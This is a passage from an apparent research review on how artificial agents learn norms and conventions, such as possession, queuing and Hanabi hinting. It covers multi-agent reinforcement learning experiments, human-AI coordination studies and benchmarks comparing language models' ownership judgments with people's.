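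In Allelopathic Harvest, α was 0.2 and β was 0.4. If an agent's classifier gives a 70% chance that the group would punish the agent in front of it, firing earns 0.2 points. If the classifier gives a 30% chance, firing loses 0.4. The reward gives an agent a reason to join in punishments, but the agent never loses points for holding fire and leaving them to others.

This version of the game had 16 agents and three colours. Half the agents preferred red and the other half preferred green. Agents took on the colour they had last planted and could turn grey when they ate, so a grey agent was probably eating without planting. The first hit froze an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removed it for another 25 steps and took away 10 points.

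The other test was a version of Clean Up, in which apples grow near a polluted river. The river had two kinds of pollution, and agents got more apples if they concentrated on cleaning one kind. As in the farming game, they had to choose the same goal and persuade enough agents to work towards it. Their colours showed what they had been doing.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with others that used the same learning method but received no classifier bonuses, in 20 runs of the farming game and 10 of Clean Up. With the bonuses, the leading crop covered more than half the field on average, and the agents earned more in total in both games, counting the harm from punishment but not the bonuses. The number of hits stayed about the same in the farming game and rose in Clean Up, so the agents did better because they changed whom they hit. In the earlier farming experiments, by contrast,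 the beam had weakened conventions.

### How a group gets stuck with a poor rule

The classifiers magnify whatever pattern of punishment appears first. If agents happen to hit red planters slightly more often than others, the classifiers predict more hits on red planters, and the bonuses then make those hits more common. Some groups settled on blue this way, although no agent preferred blue.

The growth rule in this version shows how much they lost. In each step, an empty spot grows a berry with a probability of 0.0000025 times the number of berries of its colour. For four fields of 384 berries, the table below shows how many berries an empty spot would grow in 1,000 steps at that rate, and how many points they would be worth to an agent with each taste.

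| Field | Berries per spot | Worth to agents that prefer red | Worth to agents that prefer green |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of each colour | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| All red | 0.96 | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| All green | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| All blue | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

An all-blue field is worth more than twice as much to everyone as a mixed one, so agreeing on blue is much better than not agreeing. But switching from blue to green would double the crop's value for half the agents without lowering it for the others. A group can therefore enforce a rule that helps everyone and still miss one that would help some agents more without leaving the others worse off.

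Vinitsky and colleagues also used Clean Up to test which parts of the design mattered. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents without classifiers but worse than agents with public records. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, total reward rose sharply and then fell. This may be because once everyone obeys a rule, the classifier gets no new examples of violations and stops predicting that the group would punish them.

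The designers decided that a hit meant disapproval and rewarded agents for punishing in line with the group, but they did not choose the crop or decide whom to punish. They also gave each agent a colour that showed its recent behaviour. The classifier depended on such a visible cue because it received only one image at a time.

That limit matters for possession because a single image does not show which agent arrived first. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that an early rule could be as simple as hitting anyone who might compete for a nearby berry. They propose using short video clips to allow for other kinds of norms.

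Agents can also signal disapproval without punishing anyone. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) simulated a pandemic and found that a norm of isolating when sick became established faster when agents used messages and hints as well as sanctions. However, the designers had supplied the norm.

### Inferring a rule from an apple left behind

The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* learn rules from others' behavior, without sanctions. Each agent assumes that the others all follow the same rules while pursuing their own interests. If an agent walks past an apple it would normally eat, an observer can take this as evidence of a rule against eating it.

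The setting combines parts of three Melting Pot games. Agents eat apples and clean a river that would otherwise slow the apples' growth. They have territories marked in their own colours, but the markings do not stop anyone from entering. Each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and some rules apply to only one of these roles.

The observer starts with a list of 68 possible rules. Ten of them mention property, such as "don't step onto an apple on someone else's land". After each action it sees, it updates its belief in each rule separately:

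P(rule | action) ∝ P(action | rule) × P(rule)

To estimate P(action | rule), the learner calculates the value, Q, of each action to an agent that follows the rule. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), so agents usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones.

Suppose an agent is next to an apple on someone else's land and can only take it or leave it. As in the experiments, an apple is worth 1 point and breaking a rule loses the agent 1 point. Ignoring the small penalty for moving and any later rewards, taking the apple is worth 1 without the rule and leaving it is worth 0, so the agent leaves it with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. With the rule against taking such apples, both actions are worth 0, so the agent leaves the apple half the time.

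| What the agent does | Probability with the rule | Probability without it | Effect on the odds that the rule exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the apple | 0.50 | 0.27 | Multiplied by 1.86 |
| Takes the apple | 0.50 | 0.73 | Multiplied by 0.68 |

The observer gives each rule a 5% chance at the start. After one agent leaves an apple, this rises to about 9%. After ten agents have done so, it reaches 96%, just above the 95% threshold at which the observer begins to follow the rule. If the next agent takes an apple, the probability falls to 94.7%, and the observer stops following the rule until it sees more agents comply.

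An agent might also leave the apple because the owner would attack it. In a world with weapons, the observer could mistake fear of attack for respect for the rule, unless its estimate of each action's value included that risk. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments avoid this problem because territory owners do not defend their land.

### Newcomers, generations and new rules

In the main test, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five rules, including the one about apples on others' land. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, while model-free agents had needed millions of steps to learn comparable ones. But its average belief that farmers must pay cleaners reached only 40%. Farmers often failed to pay because they had to chase a cleaner around the map to do it, so the newcomer concluded that the duty did not exist.

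The newcomer also learned many rules that nobody was following. By the end it had found 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. That is roughly four correct rules and nine incorrect ones. Some of the incorrect rules overlapped with real ones, while others described things that never happened. For example, agents cleaned the river regularly, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% polluted and concluded that doing so was forbidden.

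When the experienced agents followed all five rules, the group collected more reward and fewer apple fields stopped growing than when they followed none. The duty to clean the river helped much more than the rules about leaving apples in sparse areas, because agents gave up food to obey the apple rules.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then gave agents limited lifespans and replaced each agent that died with one that had to learn the rules from the start. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties tied to a role did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600. Each role had only two agents, so a new cleaner had just one other cleaner to learn from. Agents also chose again every ten steps which uncertain rules to follow, and often abandoned a duty halfway through.

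Finally, three agents started with no established rules and tried following some at random. When one agent happened to follow a rule, the others became more likely to believe in it and follow it too. Groups often converged on shared rules this way, without any punishment.

In about four of the 13 runs, groups came to believe that they should keep off others' land, and a rule against stepping onto others' apples was equally common. (The paper prints these frequencies as "0.31%", but with 13 runs they must be proportions.) A rule against moving while facing east appeared in about six runs. The agents came to respect property without instruction or enforcement, but they had no better reason to adopt the property rules than the rule about facing east.

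The designers also built in much of what the agents needed to learn property rules. They marked each agent's land, included property rules in the list of possible rules, and gave agents a preference for following any rule they believed in. The list had no rule that holders should give way to newcomers, so these agents could not have learned the anti-bourgeois convention even from a group that followed it perfectly.

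### NormGym

Language models come with extensive knowledge of human customs, so a familiar rule is a poor test of whether they can learn a new one. For NormGym, Li and colleagues therefore made up 50 arbitrary norms. A newcomer enters a simulated public place, such as a café, bank or library, with six to ten agents in total, including itself. It has to reach one spot, such as the counter or a seat, and then leave. It can break the hidden norm, but any agent that does so gets a red X for one step.

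| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | At most one agent at a time in a marked zone |

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café, where at least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations. At each step, a language model chooses a move and writes a guess at the norm. The last guess then stays fixed for six test episodes, three in the café and three in a new place. In every test, taking the shortest route breaks the norm. The main score, joint success, is the share of episodes in which the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation.

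The table shows results in the café. The last three rows are for comparison.

| Newcomer | Joint success, all norms | Joint success, allocation | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 30.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 48.5% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 15.2% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
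| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Deep Q-learning, better of two networks | 12.7% | 9.1% | 16.0% |
| People, best result for each norm | 88% | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 84.8% | 99.7% |

The top models mostly remained successful in new places, where Opus 5 scored 51.3%. For the human figures, Li and colleagues had fifty people try 25 of the norms and counted only the best performance on each, to show that people could solve the tasks. An average person might do considerably worse.

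The deep Q-learning agents trained for a million steps on each norm and still did badly. Without penalties for collisions and violations, they reached 98–100% of their goals but usually broke the norm. With the penalties, they waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they never moved. The penalty for a violation was 20 points, the combined value of both goals, so standing still was safe for an agent that had not learned the norm.

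### Sharing seats and space

Opus 5 and people both did worst on the allocation family of norms, which require an agent to keep track of others as well as itself. Six assign doors or seating areas by shirt colour, two set the order in which agents fill seats, and three limit who can be in a zone at once. The comparison between models uses only 33 café episodes each. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 16 and Opus 5 in 10.

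The norm closest to possession allows only one agent in a zone, so a newcomer must stay out while another agent is there. The newcomer gives up little, because in the tests the occupant leaves as soon as the newcomer reaches the edge. Li and colleagues do not report separate scores for this norm.

The simulation could also test possession more directly. An agent that walks into an occupied square pushes the occupant onto a neighbouring one, so a newcomer can take someone's seat by force, but the newcomer loses 5 points for the collision whichever norm applies. The designers could remove that penalty and have the community disapprove of pushing in some runs and of refusing to move in others. A model that has absorbed human customs might learn the rule against pushing faster.

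### Learning from one's own mistakes

The language models learned mainly from their own violations. Their beliefs improved less after they saw others punished and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, although the agents kept breaking norms after that. People more often said they had relied on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence.

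In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to stay more than six squares away from anyone with a different shirt colour. Over 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without getting a red X. The model dropped the rule only when it got a red X itself. The Bayesian observer in the apple example would have reacted much sooner, since ten contrary actions would have lowered the probability it gave a rule from 95% to about 30%. But it only had to choose from a list of rules, while the language model had to come up with the right one.

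Part of this gap may come from how the models received information. According to Li and colleagues, the written prompt stated when a model had been sanctioned, but others' sanctions appeared as red crosses in an image. The model's record of recent steps also included only its own sanctions. Describing everyone's sanctions in words would show how much of the difficulty lies in detecting them in the image.

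Like the Bayesian newcomer, the models inferred rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were made up, and many of these were about areas to avoid. In one case it correctly described how to queue but added a nonexistent exit route and several areas to keep clear. These extra restrictions may not lead to violations, but they can make an agent take detours or give up space that nobody else claims.

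Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its joint success rose from 0% to 13.7% when training covered both choosing its own moves and judging whether other agents' moves broke the norm. In separate exercises, its accuracy at judging others' moves on unfamiliar norms reached 83.6%, but in the full simulation it hardly changed its beliefs after observing other agents.

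## Trained agents and human players compared, from 2019

In NormGym, people and language models tried the same tasks, but the designers had made up the norms. To find out whether agents reach the conventions people use, researchers have to compare the conventions that agents and people settle on in the same game.

Researchers have compared trained agents with human players in three games since 2019. In two of them, Overcooked and Hanabi, all players share one reward, so nobody can gain by taking something from a partner. In the third, a river-cleaning game, players keep the apples they pick, but the researchers compared how agents and people shared the cleaning, not who got which apples.

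### Cleaning a river

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared groups of five agents with groups of five people in the game Clean Up, where apples in an orchard grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Players get a point for each apple they pick and nothing for cleaning the river, and they have to leave the orchard to clean it. Everyone does better if the group keeps the river clean, but each player does better still if the others do the cleaning.

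A group could take turns cleaning or divide the work by territory, with each player looking after one stretch of river. Agents in earlier experiments had reached both solutions, depending on the motives their designers gave them.

The experimenters trained 120 agents for each of two conditions and recruited 120 people, who played seven two-minute rounds in each condition. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, participants saw all the others in the same colour and could see only their own bar.

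The agents had a built-in concern for reputation. On top of its apples, each agent received

−α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

where c is how much the agent has cleaned recently and c̄ is the group's average. With α at about 2.7 and β at about 0.18, falling one unit below the average hurts an agent 15 times as much as rising one unit above it. Agents in the anonymous condition had the same concern, but they could only take account of players within nine squares.

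| Average per round | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | People, anonymous | People, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps the group spent cleaning | 299 | 422 | 337 | 396 |
| Group's total score | 339 | 604 | 982 | 1,227 |
| Territoriality | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Turn-taking | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

When players were identifiable, both agents and people cleaned more, scored higher, overlapped more in the river and took turns more. McKee and colleagues treat the agents' results as predictions about people, and all four predictions were in the right direction.

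The territoriality score equals 1 divided by the average number of players who visited each spot in the river. It is 1 if all five players keep to separate stretches and 0.2 if all five go everywhere. In the identifiable condition, an average of nearly three people visited each spot, so the human groups had little resembling territories.

The turn-taking score depends on the order in which players enter the river to clean. A turn scores 0 if the same player took the previous turn, 0.25 if one other turn came in between, and so on up to 1 for four or more. A strict rotation of five players scores close to 1, and two players alternating score about 0.25. If a random player took each turn, the average would be about 0.59.

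By that standard, the identifiable agents were clearly rotating, but the human groups' order was close to random in both conditions. The increase in the human turn-taking score was statistically significant, and human groups with higher scores also earned more. But a group in which one or two players do most of the cleaning scores below 0.59, so the human score could have risen simply because more people did some of the work.

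Because people react more slowly than agents, the experimenters made apples grow back more than twice as fast in the human version of the game and let the river get nearly twice as dirty before apples stopped growing. Human rounds were also twice as long. The direction of each change is therefore easier to compare between people and agents than its size.

Human players worried more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (an average of 4.03 on a seven-point scale) than when they were anonymous (1.82). They brought this concern to the game themselves, whereas the designers built it into the agents. The match between people and agents suggests that the designers chose a realistic motive, but agents rewarded only for apples might have behaved quite differently.

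Even clear territories in the river would not have been evidence that a group's players respected possession. Looking after a stretch of river is a chore, so nobody has a reason to take a stretch from another player.

### Self-play agents in a human kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the simplified version of Overcooked that later studies adopted. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for a shared 20 points. Some of the five kitchens call for a convention. In Coordination Ring, for example, the cooks can both walk clockwise or both anticlockwise around a counter, but block each other if they choose different directions.

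The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in populations of three. For a third kind, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half of the recordings to train a neural network to predict what a person would do next, a method called behavioural cloning. In most kitchens, these agents began training in self-play and gradually switched to playing with this clone. A second clone, trained on the other half of the recordings, stood in for a person during testing.

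The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the proxy. The agents trained with a clone did considerably better with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and paired each with one kind of agent. The clone-trained agents again scored significantly higher overall than the other two kinds. They scored highest in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two in the rest.

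The clone-trained agents' lead over the self-play agents was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the proxy could not do. Before the analysis, the researchers discarded 41 games, including many in which people just watched the agent or got in its way. With these games included, the lead with people fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

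In Coordination Ring, a self-play agent usually expected all traffic in a given part of the kitchen to go one way. People had no such preference, so the agent often ran into them and kept doing so until they gave way. A blocked passage is the closest thing in Overcooked to a dispute over space, and the agent, the less flexible player, won. The researchers do not report whether it mattered who had entered the passage first.

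The clone-trained agents were more flexible. They kept to the shortest route when carrying a dish to collect soup, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this flexibility came from the clone's resemblance to people or just from its erratic play, which would have exposed the agents to more situations. They thought the second explanation unlikely, but did not rule out that enough variety in training could recover most of the lost performance.

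### Partners at different stages of skill

A later experiment showed that varied partners could indeed replace human data. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a two-stage method called Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Save three copies of each: one before training, one when it reaches half its final reward, and one at the end.
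2. Freeze these 96 copies so that they no longer learn, and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

The different starting points lead to different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise. The earlier copies stand in for less skilled partners. Since none of the partners can change, the new agent has to adapt to them.

To find out which kind of variety mattered, the researchers also trained agents only with fully trained partners whose networks were either all of the same type or of four types. The table shows average deliveries per game across all five kitchens.

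| Test partner | Partners at three stages | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained partners, four network types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Training with less skilled partners more than doubled the agents' deliveries with the human proxy. The number of partners mattered less. Agents trained with copies of four self-play agents made 8.4 deliveries with the proxy, and those trained with copies of 128 made 10.8.

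Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with agents trained by different methods. People delivered significantly more dishes with Fictitious Co-Play agents than with self-play agents, agents trained together in a population of 32, or clone-trained agents (p < 0.001 for each). Participants earned ten cents a dish, and their average bonus of $6.74 works out to about 3.4 dishes a game across all partners.

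After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred. They favoured Fictitious Co-Play agents over every other kind, though only narrowly over clone-trained agents (p = 0.047). They also preferred clone-trained agents to population-trained agents, even though participants delivered about as many dishes with each. Some participants complained of partners that got stuck until the participant moved out of the way.

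Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen and used half the data for training and half for the proxy, so the comparison does not show that human data is useless. They suggest that combining varied partners with human-like ones might work even better.

An agent can also do well with people without reaching their conventions itself. A Fictitious Co-Play agent learns to fit in with whichever convention its partner follows. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. But it may have done so only because it had learned to work around many partners.

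People may not share a single convention for an agent to match. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study with 25 people in which different conventions appeared in Coordination Ring. The most successful agent there had trained with partners chosen to have different conventions, and it was the only agent to score significantly higher than the 3.25 points people averaged with an expert human partner.

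Partners trained only to score points also lack some of the preferences people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which a person wants to make tomato soup, but a Fictitious Co-Play agent keeps adding onions and produces a mixture worth no points. An agent could similarly fail to cooperate with a person who thinks of one pot as theirs, because none of its training partners had a reason to care whose pot it was.

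### New partners in new kitchens

Adding more training partners can make it harder for an agent to learn to adapt. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed this with a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob tries to guess the number. They play 16 rounds and Bob learns the right answer after each, so he has time to work out Alice's code. But as the number of training partners grew, a single agent trained to play Bob relied more on a fixed strategy instead of adapting to its partner.

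Ni and colleagues did better by grouping partners that worked well together and training a specialist for each group. During play, another network infers the partner's intent and chooses the specialist. This combination also outperformed a single agent in Overcooked with simulated partners.

Most of these agents were trained and tested in the same kitchen. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied both the kitchen and the partner. They trained a set of partners by self-play across randomly generated kitchens and saved copies from early, middle and late training. They then trained a new agent with these partners, also in random kitchens.

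The new agent also had to predict what the game would look like after the next step. That depends partly on what its partner does, so the agent has to learn something about its partner to predict well. Without this task, agents from different training runs coordinated less well with each other.

Varying only the kitchen had already helped self-play agents work with strangers, but it did not eliminate incompatible habits. When holding an onion below a pot, some of the partners trained across many kitchens tended to use that pot, while others tended to walk left. In a simpler game, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. When both the layout and the partner were new, agents trained only on varied layouts scored about half as much as those trained on varied layouts and partners.

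Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play with six kinds of agent in two of the original kitchens. The team's own agent had not trained in these kitchens, while four of the other five kinds had. People still scored significantly higher with the team's agent than with any of the others. They also rated it the most adaptable partner, and the least frustrating and obstructive.

The experiment gives practical information about working with strangers, but less about which conventions people use, because an agent that adapts well has less need for a convention of its own.

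### A benchmark built from human Hanabi games

Researchers have far more recordings of people playing Hanabi. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live for the AH2AC2 benchmark (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025). The players use the H-Group conventions, a published collection of strategies that they learn, combine and adapt.

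From these games, the researchers made two human proxies for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player. They began with behavioural cloning, but clones cope badly with situations that are missing from the recordings. The researchers therefore gave the clones further training by self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play. This stage minimises

(1 − λ) L + λ KL(clone ‖ proxy)

where L is the usual reinforcement learning loss, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and KL measures how far the proxy's action probabilities are from the clone's. Suppose the clone would give a hint with probability 0.9 and play a card with probability 0.1. The penalty before weighting is 0.37 if the proxy does each half the time, and 1.76 if it swaps the two probabilities.

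Dizdarević and colleagues checked whether the proxies still played like people by pairing them with the original clones and testing how well the proxies predicted human moves. They also compared the proxies' hints and plays with those in the recordings.

Other researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with the proxies if they register the experiment in advance. The proxies and most of the recordings remain private so that nobody can tailor an agent to them, but anyone can train on a public set of 3,079 games. An optional second test measures how well an agent predicts people's moves. In 2025, the methods the benchmark's designers tried, including an agent built on the language model DeepSeek-R1, had considerable difficulty playing in a way that suited the proxies.

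A good score on this benchmark means that an agent coordinates well with players who know the H-Group conventions. Someone who learned Hanabi from friends might use few of those conventions.

### The convention gap

A low score with an unfamiliar partner suggests that two players have different conventions, but it does not reveal what those conventions are. Fukushima and Puphal, in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (October 2026), used a more direct measure called the convention gap. Each time a player plays a card, a program calculates the probability that it will fail. The program uses only what the hints literally state and the cards that the player can see. The gap is

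average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

Suppose a player knows only that a card is red, and the team needs a red 2. Hanabi has ten red cards: three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. If the only one in view is the 1 already on the table, nine remain and two of them are playable, so the card would fail with probability 7/9, or 78%. But if the partner gives colour hints only for playable cards, the card is safe to play. If a team plays 100 cards like this and fails twice, the gap between the 78% and 2% failure rates is 76 percentage points.

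A positive gap does not prove that players share a code, because a partner who mentions useful cards more often than useless ones would also produce one.

Fukushima and Puphal compared 425 human games from hanab.live with games played by off-belief learning agents. The agents ranged from level 1, which uses no conventions, to level 5, which uses the most. The table shows gaps in percentage points.

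| Plays | Level 1 | Level 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plays | 1.57 | 21.68 | 26.16 |
| Card just hinted by colour | 1.0 | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| Card just hinted by number | 3.7 | 11.9 | 20.1 |
| Card hinted earlier | 1.3 | 6.4 | 16.8 |
| Played just after a colour hint to a different card | | 13.7 | 61.3 |
| Played just after a number hint to a different card | | 10.3 | 41.1 |

People had a larger gap than even the level 5 agents. Better play does not explain this, since people averaged 18.52 points a game and level 5 agents averaged 24.16.

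Trained agents and human players both treated a colour hint as a sign that the card was safe to play. This convention is not very arbitrary, because a partner who can give only a few hints has an obvious reason to use them on playable cards.

People differed most from the agents when they used a hint about one card to get their partner to play another. In one such convention, called the finesse, the partner plays an unhinted card from an agreed position in their hand. Based on the literal information, 69.6% of the 193 human plays that fit this pattern would be expected to fail, but 5.7% did. The level 5 agents rarely made such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to represent hints of this kind, because it interprets each past action as if a fixed earlier policy had produced it.

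Plays that follow a hint to a different card make up about 4% of people's plays and 0.5% of level 5 agents' plays. They account for about 2.1 of the 4.5 points between people and level 5, calculated by multiplying each share by its gap. The rest is the net effect of larger differences in opposite directions. People do better with cards hinted earlier, while level 5 agents more often play a card immediately after a colour hint.

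The H-Group community publishes and teaches the finesse, so the people in these games did not invent it as they played. Even near-strangers, who played together only once in the sample and appeared in few other games, had a gap of 22.1 points. Fukushima and Puphal therefore compared agents that learned by trial and error with people who had learned a system from others. Their results do not show what people would settle on without lessons.

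Blocking one convention did not necessarily stop agents from using the information it relied on. When Fukushima and Puphal prevented level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the agents often waited a turn and then played it. Their average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The drop was almost three times as large when the researchers stopped them from playing any card they knew only by colour. A test of possession could have the same problem. If researchers removed the paint that marks a claimed wall, for example, agents might still recognise the holder by where it was standing.

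### What human proxies preserve and lose

Fukushima and Puphal also tested whether an agent trained to imitate human play keeps human conventions. They trained the agent on 1,700 of the public AH2AC2 games. It scored zero in every game with copies of itself, so they tested it with a level 5 agent.

The clone kept the most common convention. When it played the newest card in its hand immediately after a colour hint, its gap was 59.9 points, close to level 5's 56.8. But after a colour hint to a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. It had learned that people sometimes play their newest card without any hint about it, but not when to do so, and its own plays of this kind failed 95.5% of the time.

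A clone of level 5 play, trained on the same amount of data, kept most of the original agent's pattern of conventions. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that the human clone lost conventions that were rare in its training data. The human clone's partner could also be part of the reason. Level 5 agents seldom use the finesse, so a person who read their hints as finesses would make mistakes too.

The results apply to simple clones trained on a small sample. Fukushima and Puphal did not test the AH2AC2 proxies, which learned from 147,621 games and had further training by self-play. Clones of level 5 play became more accurate with more data, so the AH2AC2 proxies may have kept some of the rarer human conventions.

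In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues found that the clones they used as human proxies sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other. They therefore programmed a clone to act at random after three steps in the same position. When two cooks blocked each other, who moved could depend on this rule, which made the clones a poor guide to how people decide who gives way. The clones also had no memory, so they could not have learned to give way to whoever was there first.

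A clone of people who respect possession could be unreliable for a similar reason. If people almost always leave occupied patches alone, recordings of their play will contain few intrusions and few responses to them. The clone might learn to stay off occupied patches but have no human example of how to respond when another agent walks onto its own patch.

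## Ownership judgments and conventions in language models

Human writing contains many disputes over who holds what, while recordings of people playing a game may contain few. Language models learn to predict text from this writing, which includes court cases about lost property and parents' advice about other children's toys. An agent built on a language model may therefore have learned human conventions about possession before it interacts with another agent, whereas the apple-field agents started from random movements.

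Good behaviour is harder to interpret in language-model agents because an agent that leaves an occupied patch alone may have learned to do so from the other agents, or may be repeating what people have written. A model can also know a rule, follow it or settle on a new one without being able to do the others. It knows a rule if it can say what the rule requires, and follows it if it acts accordingly, even when it loses something by doing so. To settle on a new rule, several agents have to reach the same one when their training text doesn't favour any. In NormGym, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol followed rules stated in its prompt far more reliably than rules it had to infer.

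### Who owns the amber?

In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what models know about ownership. They wrote 42 short disputes, each with two to four claimants, for a test called COAT. They then compared the judgments of 108 adults in China with those of 24 model configurations, each a model with particular settings. Respondents divided 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly they felt the thing belonged to each, and were told to give intuitions, not legal opinions. Each configuration judged every dispute five times, in Chinese.

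In one dispute, someone digs a piece of amber out of wet sand on a public beach, but a wave carries it off before they can pick it up. Another person, unaware of this, later finds the amber nearby and takes it. People typically gave all 100 points to the later finder. The models formed two groups, one typically giving the later finder 40 points and the other 70.

The table shows this dispute and five others. A typical answer is the most central one in a group of similar answers. Where the table gives two numbers, the respondents formed two groups.

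| Dispute | Points given to | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person uncovers amber and loses it to a wave; another picks it up | The person who picks it up | 100 | 40 and 70 |
| One person inherits a cottage; another lives in it for years | The heir | 89 | 45 |
| One person provides grass; another weaves it into a rabbit | The weaver | 90 | 80 |
| One person provides iron; another forges it into a sword | The smith | 14 and 70 | 70 |
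| One partner buys a tent that both use | The buyer | 51 and 100 | 70 |
| A dog gets lost; the finder cares for it for years | The original owner | No clear groups | 40 and 65 |

In the cottage dispute, the heir keeps the documents, while the occupant believes the owner has abandoned the place. The occupant repairs it and pays for its upkeep, and the neighbours gradually come to regard the occupant as the owner.

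In both the amber and cottage cases, the second person ends up with the item. People typically gave that person 100 points for the amber but only 11 for the cottage, presumably because the cottage already had an owner. The models typically gave the second person 55 points for the cottage and either 40 or 70 for the amber, a difference of 15 points in either direction. They distinguished much less sharply than people did between taking something nobody holds and taking something that belongs to someone.

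A bourgeois agent that looks only at who holds a thing now would agree with people about the amber and disagree about the cottage. A rule of first possession fits human judgments in these two disputes better, and Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that preschoolers infer ownership from first possession. That rule doesn't explain all the answers, since people gave most of the grass rabbit to the weaver rather than to the person who had the grass first.

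### Similar averages, different opinions

Xiao and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers by counting the points that would have to move to make them identical. If one respondent divides the points 100–0 and another 70–30, 30 points would have to move, so their similarity is 0.70. The average similarity was 0.698 between a person and a model, 0.700 between two people, and 0.829 between two models.

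On average, a model's answers were about as similar to a person's as two people's answers were to each other. This can happen even if no model shares anyone's opinion. Suppose half of a large group of people give all the points to one claimant and the other half give them all to the other. Two people picked at random have an average similarity of about 0.5. A model that always splits the points evenly also has a similarity of 0.5 with every person, and two such models have a similarity of 1 with each other.

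The models tended to compromise more than people did. Xiao and colleagues scored each answer by how evenly it divided the points, from 0 if one claimant got everything to 1 for an equal split. Models averaged 0.788 and people 0.506. A 76–24 split between two claimants scores about 0.80, and an 89–11 split scores about 0.50.

Models also converged on a single judgment in 11 of the 14 disputes where people formed distinct camps. In the tent dispute, their judgment fell between the two human camps, while in the sword dispute it matched that of the larger camp. Models formed distinct camps in five other disputes, where people did not.

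Compromise is a reasonable way to report an opinion about a dispute, but it does not settle who should yield. An agent that finds the amber has to either take it or leave it. The bourgeois rule prevents fights because both sides can follow it to the same definite answer. A belief that the amber is 60% someone else's does not provide such an answer.

### Material value and public recognition

The disputes over a grass rabbit, an iron sword and a gold necklace were each between the person who provided the material and the person who made the object. Both people and models gave less to the maker as the material became more valuable. From grass to gold, the maker's average share fell by 43 points among people and 21 among models.

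Xiao and colleagues compared disputes that differed in whether other people regarded a later holder as the owner. With more public recognition, models gave the later holder 16 points more, while people gave about 4 points less. This fits the cottage dispute, where the neighbours' opinion may have strengthened the occupant's claim in the models' judgments but apparently did little to weaken the heir's claim in people's judgments.

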